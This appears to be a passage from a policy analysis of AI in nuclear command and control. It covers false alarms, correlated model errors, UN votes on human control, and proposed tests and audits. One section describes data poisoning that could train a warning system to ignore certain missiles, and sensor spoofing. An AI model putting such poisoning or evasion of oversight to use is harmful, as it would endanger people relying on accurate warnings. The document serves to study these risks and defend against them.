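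The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a good reason to disagree with participants in the 2025 workshop, who counted rule-based early-warning software among the low-stakes uses of AI. The alarms led bomber crews to start their engines, even though the computers involved made no decisions and only processed, displayed or passed on warning data.

### Options, targets and orders

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Cotton as wanting decision support that would let him return with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of "a couple of hours" when a president asked how to carry out an idea. This would help in a slowly developing crisis, but in a surprise attack the president would still have to choose from the prepared list because the missiles would arrive within half an hour.

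If the software left out a good option, the president's briefing would still look complete. Scharre and Depp also ask whether an officer may simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or must first study the data and form a separate judgement. Either practice would be consistent with the official promise to keep a human in the loop.

Target planning involves matching weapons to targets and working out routes and timing. Davis does not describe the Air Force's new planning software as AI. Hays thinks AI could help revise plans during a war and estimate which forces had survived a first strike. A president who picks an option from a short list has no time to check the targets behind it. If one of those targets came from an outdated record, like the one behind the Minab strike, the president might see only a single line describing an attack on military sites.

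Major General Ty Neuman, the head of strategic plans at the Air Force's nuclear command, wants AI to choose the routes that messages take, because he expects future networks to send signals "in 100 different directions", some through equipment an enemy has compromised. No operator could find the fastest safe path in time. Authentication codes would still protect an order against forgery, but they can't guarantee its delivery. A poor choice of route could delay an order, as happened to the messages for the *Liberty* in 1967. Hays adds that automatic rerouting might cut some leaders out of a conference, which would leave the decision to whoever was still connected.

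Maintenance is the least controversial use. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same panel as Neuman that AI could study past faults to predict failures and plan upgrades. If the AI missed a failing radio, operators would normally switch to another. But if one program scheduled repairs for all the backups and made the same mistake about each, several links could fail in the same crisis.

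### No real attacks to learn from

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that no training data exist for fighting a nuclear war. This is a serious problem for software that would judge an enemy's intentions or recommend a response. It is less of a problem for detecting rockets, because satellites have recorded decades of missile tests and space launches, as well as missiles fired in recent wars.

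A classifier can therefore learn to recognise a launch from real examples, but there are no real examples of a surprise attack by a thousand missiles, or of how a government behaves in the week before it orders one. Engineers have to simulate those cases, and a simulation includes only what its designers thought of. They can miss something important, as the designers of the Thule radar did when they failed to consider echoes from the Moon.

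Years of faultless service would provide less reassurance than one might expect. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent cases, statisticians can say with about 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. In the first half of 1980, American duty officers conferred 69 times about a possible threat to North America, or about 138 times a year at that rate. An AI system would need about seven years to handle 1,000 such cases. If it judged all of them correctly, the upper limit on its errors would be:

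3 / 1,000 = 0.3 per cent of cases

0.003 × 138 ≈ 0.4 false attacks a year

A system could run for seven years without error and still be prone to a false report of attack every two and a half years on average. Engineers could test the system on many more recorded or simulated signals, but they would still have to guess how closely those resembled the next unusual event.

### Two programs that make the same mistake

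Scharre and Depp ask whether the United States should extend dual phenomenology to software. Two AI systems with different algorithms and training data would have to agree before anyone relied on the result, so an enemy who had learned to fool one would still have to fool the other.

The idea is sensible, but independence is hard to achieve. Two contractors might train their systems on the same government simulation of a Russian attack, or build them on the same commercial model. Even without such links, separately written programs can fail on the same difficult cases, as Knight and Leveson found in 1986.

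Engineers can at least measure the overlap. Suppose each system misjudges 1 per cent of 10,000 difficult test scenes. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong about the same scene only once:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If both are wrong about the same 40 scenes, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, as with sensors that share false alarms. The test would miss any shared error that did not appear in the 10,000 scenes.

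### Corrupted data and intruders

An enemy could attack an AI system in several ways. Data poisoning means inserting misleading examples into the training data, for instance so that the system learns to ignore a certain kind of missile. Spoofing means feeding false signals to a sensor while the system is running. An intruder inside the network could also alter the data before they reach the screen.

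Neuman gave corrupted data as a reason to keep a person in the loop, since AI is "only as good as the data that is fed into it". But a person who sees only the corrupted data is no more likely than the machine to detect the problem, so keeping people in the loop guards against corrupted data only if they also have a separate source to check.

Participants in the 2025 workshop expected AI to make hackers more efficient, and warned that hackers can get around the safeguards of supposedly secure models almost instantly. Hays adds that every AI component in nuclear command gives an enemy one more thing to attack.

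Designers could limit the damage by isolating AI systems from other networks, an option the workshop discussed. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, and Davis says his command already uses machine learning to watch for intruders.

### Whether AI could give a president more time

Most writing about AI in nuclear systems is pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a chatbot-assisted search that returned several hundred works published since 2022, which were mostly negative. The search is only a rough guide because its author excluded articles that expressed the American military's views, which would probably have been more favourable.

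The case for AI is stronger than this balance of opinion suggests. Software could compare the displays at different command posts within seconds, which would probably have exposed the false attack of June 1980 almost at once. It could also check a warning against weather, the sun's position, space launches and known faults, which a tired officer might forget to do. Scharre and Depp argue that better detection would also make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, so leaders would have less reason to fear one.

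In Blair's timeline, the steps before and after the president's deliberation take 20 minutes and leave seven for the decision. If software cut three minutes from those steps, the president would have ten minutes to decide, over 40 per cent more.

The president would gain those three minutes only if nobody used them for something else. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that rapid analysis would encourage rapid decisions and so speed up the whole conflict. At a later meeting, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one speaker argued that slow human diplomacy can help calm a crisis. Telephone calls to sensor sites also take up some of the 20 minutes, and they are the most valuable part of the procedure if the warning is false.

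A government can gain time without AI. The 2025 workshop recommended comparing each AI proposal with changes in doctrine and simpler technology. For example, giving up launch on warning would give the president far more than three extra minutes. Doing so has military disadvantages, but they are easier to assess than the error rate of software that has never been tested in a real attack.

AI therefore seems most useful as an additional check that cannot remove anything from the screen. It could flag that a warning resembles sunlight on clouds, while officers could still see the original signal and overrule the AI. Letting it suppress alarms would create a different danger, because an enemy might learn how to make a real attack look like a fault.

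### Shared satellites and conventional wars

Rules for nuclear command offer limited protection if errors can enter from outside it. Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, satellites, networks or data between conventional and nuclear missions. American infrared satellites, for example, watch for nuclear attack but also detect conventional missiles fired at troops. An enemy might blind one of these satellites to protect its conventional missiles, and Washington could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike.

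Something similar happened to Russia in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in the south of the country, that forms part of its nuclear early-warning system. Ukraine was fighting a conventional war and had no nuclear weapons, which made a nuclear response less likely. The same attack by a nuclear power would have been much harder for Moscow to interpret.

Entanglement is increasing as more data reach the people who warn of attack. Correll told senators that adding "non-traditional sensors" to the attack-warning system would improve its accuracy at a reasonable cost. Strategic Command is also working with other commands on what Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, will need from the warning system. Participants at the 2026 meeting discussed proposals to use commercial systems in future NC3. A larger number of satellites is harder for an enemy to destroy,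 but a commercial operator may have weaker security than the armed forces, and analysts may know less about how it processed its images.

AI adds to this problem by making it practical to combine such sources. For example, a model analysing a conventional war might wrongly report that an enemy is moving its nuclear missiles out of their bases. An analyst could include the claim in an intelligence summary that Strategic Command's staff read before a warning arrives from a satellite. The model's mistake would make the satellite warning more believable, even though the launch system itself contains no AI.

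There is no public evidence that this has happened in nuclear command. But the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 showed that a chatbot's mistake about a nuclear programme could enter ordinary intelligence reporting and cause military forces to move. Requiring human approval of nuclear orders would not have prevented this.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of any state's nuclear command. States hide some of their nuclear weapons on trucks or submarines so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. If an enemy seems able to find those weapons with AI, the state that owns them may feel pressure to use them before losing them.

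Mishra and Reiner describe computer-vision software that searches satellite images for mobile launchers and nuclear submarines. The submarines must be in port or on the surface, because satellite cameras cannot see deep underwater. Navies find submerged submarines mainly by sound, and AI might help to pick out their faint noise from that of the sea.

Even for trucks, recognising a launcher in an image is only part of the task. Suppose that analysts take 30 minutes to find a launcher in a satellite image, and that a missile needs another 30 minutes to arrive. If the launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour, it could by then be anywhere within 40 kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 5 kilometres, the attacker needs about 64 warheads to cover the area:

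(40 / 5)² = 64

If AI finds the launcher instantly, only the 30-minute flight remains. The launcher could be up to 20 kilometres away, and the attacker needs about 16 warheads:

(20 / 5)² = 16

Faster analysis reduces the number of warheads needed by three quarters, but using 16 warheads on one truck is still a poor exchange. The calculation leaves out roads, which limit where a truck can go, and tunnels and decoys, which help hide it. The attacker would gain much more from tracking the launcher continuously and correcting the missile's course in flight. This would require many satellites or drones as well as good software.

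An attacker would also need to find almost every launcher. If a state has 100 launchers and an attack destroys 95, the remaining five might still destroy five cities. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is sceptical of claims that very advanced AI would transform deterrence. Her doubts seem justified for the near future, particularly about submarines.

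A country may start to fear for its missile launchers long before an enemy is confident enough to attack them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries' beliefs about technological progress affect the risks they are willing to take with AI in nuclear forces. A government that overestimated its enemy's AI might send its missiles out of their bases early in a crisis, authorise more officers to launch them, or adopt launch on warning. Each of these steps would raise the risk of accidental war, even if the enemy's AI did not work.

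### Russia, China and the smaller nuclear powers

Evidence about other countries is thin. Official statements and foreign intelligence assessments reveal something about how fast each state might have to decide, but very little about its software:

| State | Pressure to decide quickly | Public evidence on AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | High, with many missiles in silos | Perimeter is partly automatic; little is known about machine learning |
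| China | Rising, as it prepares to launch on warning | Published research and plans; no confirmed system |
| Britain | Low, with a submarine always at sea | A promise of human political control |
| France | Low, for the same reason | A joint statement on human control |
| India | High in a war with Pakistan | No confirmed system |
| Pakistan | High in a war with India | No confirmed system |

Russia has the longest record of automating parts of nuclear command, and its officials say Perimeter still works. It is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would have to navigate long distances by itself. Scharre and Depp take both systems as signs that Russia accepts risks American officials would refuse. That is a reasonable reading of Poseidon, but Perimeter's designers defended their system as a way to avoid hasty decisions. Neither system is evidence that Russia uses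 modern machine learning to assess attacks.

Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine may increase demand for such software. It allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border. Someone would have to decide quickly whether a large group of drones met that description, and conventional air-defence computers would probably supply much of the information.

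China is changing its nuclear posture the most. For decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so its leaders did not need to decide within minutes. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress on Chinese military power describes China moving towards "early warning counterstrike", its version of launch on warning. The report says that China's infrared satellites can detect a missile within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. It estimates that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos.

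If these estimates are right, China is coming under the same time pressure that the United States and the Soviet Union faced during the Cold War, but its crews have much less experience of false alarms. Chinese military writers expect AI to speed up command, but the specialists Bresnick reviewed doubted that the armed forces had good enough data or sensors. In November 2024, China agreed with the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons. This evidence does not show whether China already uses machine learning to sort missile warnings.

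Britain and France need automation less because each keeps at least one armed submarine at sea, so its leaders could wait until an attack was certain. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This does not rule out AI in warning, planning and maintenance, and neither country has published much about whether it uses AI for these tasks.

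India and Pakistan have the least time to respond to an attack, because a missile can cross their border in minutes. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed after a flight of about seven minutes. Pakistan did not retaliate. In May 2025 India struck an air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Software might have helped Pakistan judge the missile's path in either case, but it could not have shown whether India intended a wider attack. Both governments are investing in military AI, but neither has disclosed using it in nuclear command.

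Participants in the 2025 workshop warned that such secrecy might lead states to assume the worst about each other's automation and imagine that a rival had connected its launch system directly to its sensors. A government that believed this would have reason to fear that any false alarm on the other side could lead straight to a launch, and might put its own forces on higher alert.

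## Rules for human control over nuclear use, 2022–2026

Governments have tried to reduce such fears by promising that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. By the end of 2025, at least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) had said publicly that humans would decide whether to use them. But none of the nine supported a resolution demanding human control when the United Nations General Assembly voted on it that December.

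### Promises from 2022 to 2024

In June 2022 Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control. At that summer's review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American nuclear policy review of October 2022 used similar words, and also covered decisions to stop using the weapons.

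Persuading other governments to make the same promise proved difficult. In February 2023 the United States included the promise in a declaration on military AI that it wanted others to endorse, but left it out of the revised version that November. The promise reappeared in a document that about 60 governments, but not China, endorsed at a conference in Seoul in September 2024.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment covers only the decision, so a computer could assess the warnings, write the options and choose the targets without breaking it, as long as a person made the final choice.

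The following month, Congress used the defence authorisation act for 2025 to make it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The provision is a statement of policy, with no test or penalty. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a firmer rule in 2023. Their bill would have forbidden federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

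Congressional committees draft a defence bill every year, but it becomes law only if both houses pass the same version and the president signs it. The 2027 bill had not become law by early December 2026, so nothing in its drafts about AI and nuclear launch had legal force.

The commitments cover different parts of the process:

| Commitment | Warning and analysis | Decision | Carrying out the order |
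|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French promises, 2022 | "Critical" actions | Yes | "Critical" actions |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Not expressly | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2022 promises are the broadest that any nuclear-armed state has made, but their scope depends on which actions count as "critical". The three governments have not published a list of critical actions, so each can decide for itself whether, for example, software that discards weak satellite signals is performing one.

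### Why nuclear states would not vote for human control

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies promising that systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they are applying those policies. States can withhold any information that would harm their security. The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico wrote it after consultations that began in July 2025, and pointed out that it would cost nothing and set up no new body.

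The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France spoke for the United States, Britain and itself. The only reason the three governments gave was that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they then repeated their 2022 promise. Their complaint was accurate, because the only benefits the Assembly mentioned concerned disarmament, such as checking that states had given up weapons. But Australia and Switzerland made a similar complaint and still voted in favour, so the three governments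 probably had other reasons too.

Researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggest that nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a non-binding text. Another vote that day supports this explanation for Britain and France. The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and neither country opposed it or abstained. Their concern therefore seems to have been the nuclear subject, not UN discussion of military AI. Supporting Mexico's text would also have meant accepting human control over the whole command system, without the qualification "critical".

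The United States opposed both resolutions, although it had supported a similar version of the broader one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning that the broader text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The same general hostility to international rules on AI probably contributed to the American vote on nuclear command.

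Russia's delegate set out a fuller case, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He argued that governments should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of the wider military balance, and mainly among nuclear-armed states, and that a declaration was premature without a shared definition of AI or human control. The lack of definitions is a weakness, and Switzerland also thought the resolution neglected what human control of nuclear weapons would require. But that is a reason to write definitions, and Russia's statement offered none. The resolution cites promises by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia.

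India told the committee that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It abstained because it considered the subject too complex and the concepts too unclear, and because it believed that AI might improve nuclear command, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Pakistan objected that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, RSIS reports. The objection is fair because software that helps an enemy find hidden missiles can endanger a state whose own command system contains no AI. China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear powers, according to the same analysis.

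Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win agreement, only for the nuclear states to "turn their back". The concessions won no votes from nuclear-armed states, but Switzerland said they had contributed to its vote in favour.

### What happened in 2026

The Assembly placed the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session and asked governments to raise it at treaty meetings. The next review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, according to *NPT News in Review* (2026), a newsletter from the international women's peace organisation WILPF. Shortly before the conference, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian research institute ORF, described the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

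Supporters of human control were still asking for commitments in November. Luna (2026) reported in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* that Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was promoting an initiative to stop AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction. That term includes chemical and biological weapons, so the initiative goes beyond nuclear use.

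On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference in New York with an appeal for human control of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The review conference in May had not produced a binding rule, which gave these governments much more reason to repeat the request.

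### What a person might be approving

Suppose a machine-learning program classifies a satellite signal as a missile. A second program merges the signal with radar data and estimates the size of the attack. A language model turns the result into a one-page briefing with three options. An officer reads the briefing to the president, who chooses an option. Launch crews check the codes and turn their keys.

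People made the formal decision and carried it out, so this procedure would satisfy the US–China statement. It might also satisfy the broader promises of 2022, because an officer was involved in informing the president. But the officer may have been unable to tell whether the satellite had detected a missile or sunlight on a cloud, and the president may never have learned that the software had dropped a fourth option. The experiments on pilots suggest people are poor at noticing what an automated system leaves out.

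Requiring more people to approve each step would not solve this problem if they all read the same briefing. RSIS notes that governments still have to decide what human control means, what counts as oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable when so much is secret. Those questions are easier to answer for particular equipment and procedures than for nuclear command as a whole.

### Tests that a command system could fail

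A principle is more useful to engineers and inspectors if a system can fail to meet it. Human control could become at least five testable requirements:

| Requirement | Test | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent warning channels | Put a false attack into the merged display during an exercise | Officers cannot check two sensors whose data bypass the shared software |
| Visible uncertainty | Compare the software's stated confidence with its results | Warnings marked "90 per cent" are right much less often than that |
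| Minimum decision time | Time each step from first alert to launch order | The president has less time to deliberate than before the software arrived |
| Records of data origin | Trace 20 statements in a briefing to their original sources | Staff cannot find a source, or cannot tell which statements a model wrote |
| Ability to work without AI | Switch the AI off without notice | Crews cannot assess a warning or send an order in time |

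Independent channels have the best historical support, because they helped officers reject the false attack warning of June 1980. Records of data origin would probably have exposed the false 2026 report about the Chinese ship before it circulated, if someone had opened the original intercepts. Testing crews without AI would show whether they were losing skills, as Patriot crews did after years of concentrating on missiles.

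A system's stated confidence is harder to test. Trials with only aircraft and missiles would not have revealed that the Moon could trigger a false alarm from the Thule radar. A display should therefore also show what the sensor detected, such as a bright infrared source over Montana, separately from the software's classification of it as a missile.

The minimum decision time depends on doctrine as well as technology. If software saves three minutes elsewhere, exercises should show that the president's seven minutes in Blair's timeline have become ten. But a submarine firing from near the coast would leave less time than that, so a government that adopted a fixed minimum would have to accept the risk of losing its silo missiles.

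Testers would also need to run many trials. If crews catch all of 20 false warnings, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they catch all of 300, that limit falls to about 1 per cent, provided that officers who suspect an exercise are no more alert than usual. Testers should also keep the trials off live equipment, since simulated data on live screens caused the false alarm of November 1979.

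### Reviews, risk frameworks and borrowed safeguards

In a fail-safe review, a team with access to secret systems looks for ways someone might use a nuclear weapon by mistake or without permission. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up such a review in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations. Congress required a new one in the defence authorisation act for 2022, covering the weapons, the command system and attack warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has urged other nuclear states to conduct their own reviews.

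The proposal is practical because a government can review its own forces without a treaty and without showing its secrets to a rival. It would do less to reassure other countries, which would have to trust findings they could not read. A single review would also soon be out of date if engineers kept retraining the software. Reviewers would need to return after every important change and have the authority to keep a system out of service until its faults were fixed.

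A risk assessment framework would help officials decide which uses need the most scrutiny before anyone installs them. A simple framework could ask four questions about each proposal:

- How serious would the worst plausible error be?
- Could anyone reverse its effects in time?
- Would a source outside the software reveal it?
- Which other parts of nuclear command use the same model or data?

Software that predicts when a radio will fail would normally need less scrutiny than software that classifies missile launches. Asking about shared models would show whether several low-risk tools, each approved by a different service, all depended on one supplier.

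Engineers could also borrow safeguards from nuclear weapons. Under a two-person rule for software, people from separate teams would have to approve any change to a model or its training data. A lock like a permissive action link could stop a program from running unless it matched an approved version. Engineers could keep launch codes out of any system that AI can read, much as the Department of Defense forbids weapons from storing the pattern that signals human intent.

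These measures would make tampering harder and help stop software from sending an order by itself. They would do little to prevent approved software from misleading a president, because two people can in good faith approve a model that misidentifies clouds as missiles.

The limit of one in a billion on accidental detonations is even harder to borrow. Suppose that officials set a similar limit on the chance that AI would turn a harmless signal into a false report of attack. To show this from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about three billion cases without an error. At the early-1980 rate of 138 possible threats a year, the test would take:

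3,000,000,000 / 138 ≈ 22 million years

Weapon designers can support very low estimates of the probability of failure by analysing how physical parts fail and adding several independent barriers. Nobody can yet analyse a large machine-learning model this way. Officials would do better to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and to require a separate way for people to discover its errors.

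### Checking software that rivals cannot see

Software is much harder to inspect than missiles. Satellites can photograph silos and arms control inspectors can count missiles at a base, but a computer can run one program during a visit and another an hour later. A government that showed a rival its warning software might also teach the rival how to fool it.

Cryptography only partly solves the problem of verification. A government could publish a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code calculated from the program, which would change if anyone altered the program. Inspectors could check that an archived copy still matched the fingerprint, but not that the command centre's computers were running that copy. Human control also depends on training and habits. An inspector could confirm that an officer sits at a console, but not that the officer would question what the screen shows.

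The difficulty matters less for a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons on their own, because most leaders have little reason to secretly give up their own power. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, though even the Soviet General Staff reportedly rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter. Governments are much more tempted to rely heavily on software for warning and planning, where it saves time and staff, but the US–China statement does not cover those areas.

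Governments can investigate more thoroughly at home. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the GAO examined NORAD's computers and published many of the faults it found. Auditors with security clearances could likewise apply the five tests to AI and publish the general results without the code. Their findings would reassure citizens more than rivals, but a foreign government could still learn something from a critical report that the audited body would have preferred to keep secret.

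Rivals might also share warning data instead of software. At the end of 1999, when many people feared that old computers would misread the year 2000, Russian and American officers together monitored shared data on missile launches at an air base in Colorado. Neither side had to inspect the other's programs. Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

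Such a centre could help to identify a research rocket like the one in 1995, or a satellite fault that appeared only on one side's equipment. It would help much less if one government suspected the other of planning a surprise attack, because an attacker would lie about its own launches.

### Whether declarations change anything

Sceptics argue that a government gives up nothing by promising human control, because nobody can readily check the promise and the government can decide later what it meant. The record gives them some support. The United States dropped the nuclear promise from its declaration on military AI within a year. Three years after the promises of 2022, participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop still knew of no agreed American process for judging proposals to put AI into nuclear command.

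Supporters reply that declarations affect what armed forces buy and how they train. Officials can write the promise into contracts as a requirement, and officers can cite it when objecting to a new tool. Australia's delegate made a similar argument when explaining the country's vote for the UN resolution, saying that it sent an important "demand signal" about human control.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase at least as vague as "human control". But it also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them, so a team that wants to build one must persuade those officials at both stages. The promises to keep nuclear use under human control have no publicly known equivalent to these reviews.

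The US promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use has at least survived a change of government. The Biden administration made it in 2022, and the Trump administration repeated it with Britain and France in October 2025, even as it voted against the resolution. Better evidence of the promise's effect would be a contract for new warning software that required a direct view of the sensor data, and a record of officials rejecting a product that did not provide one.
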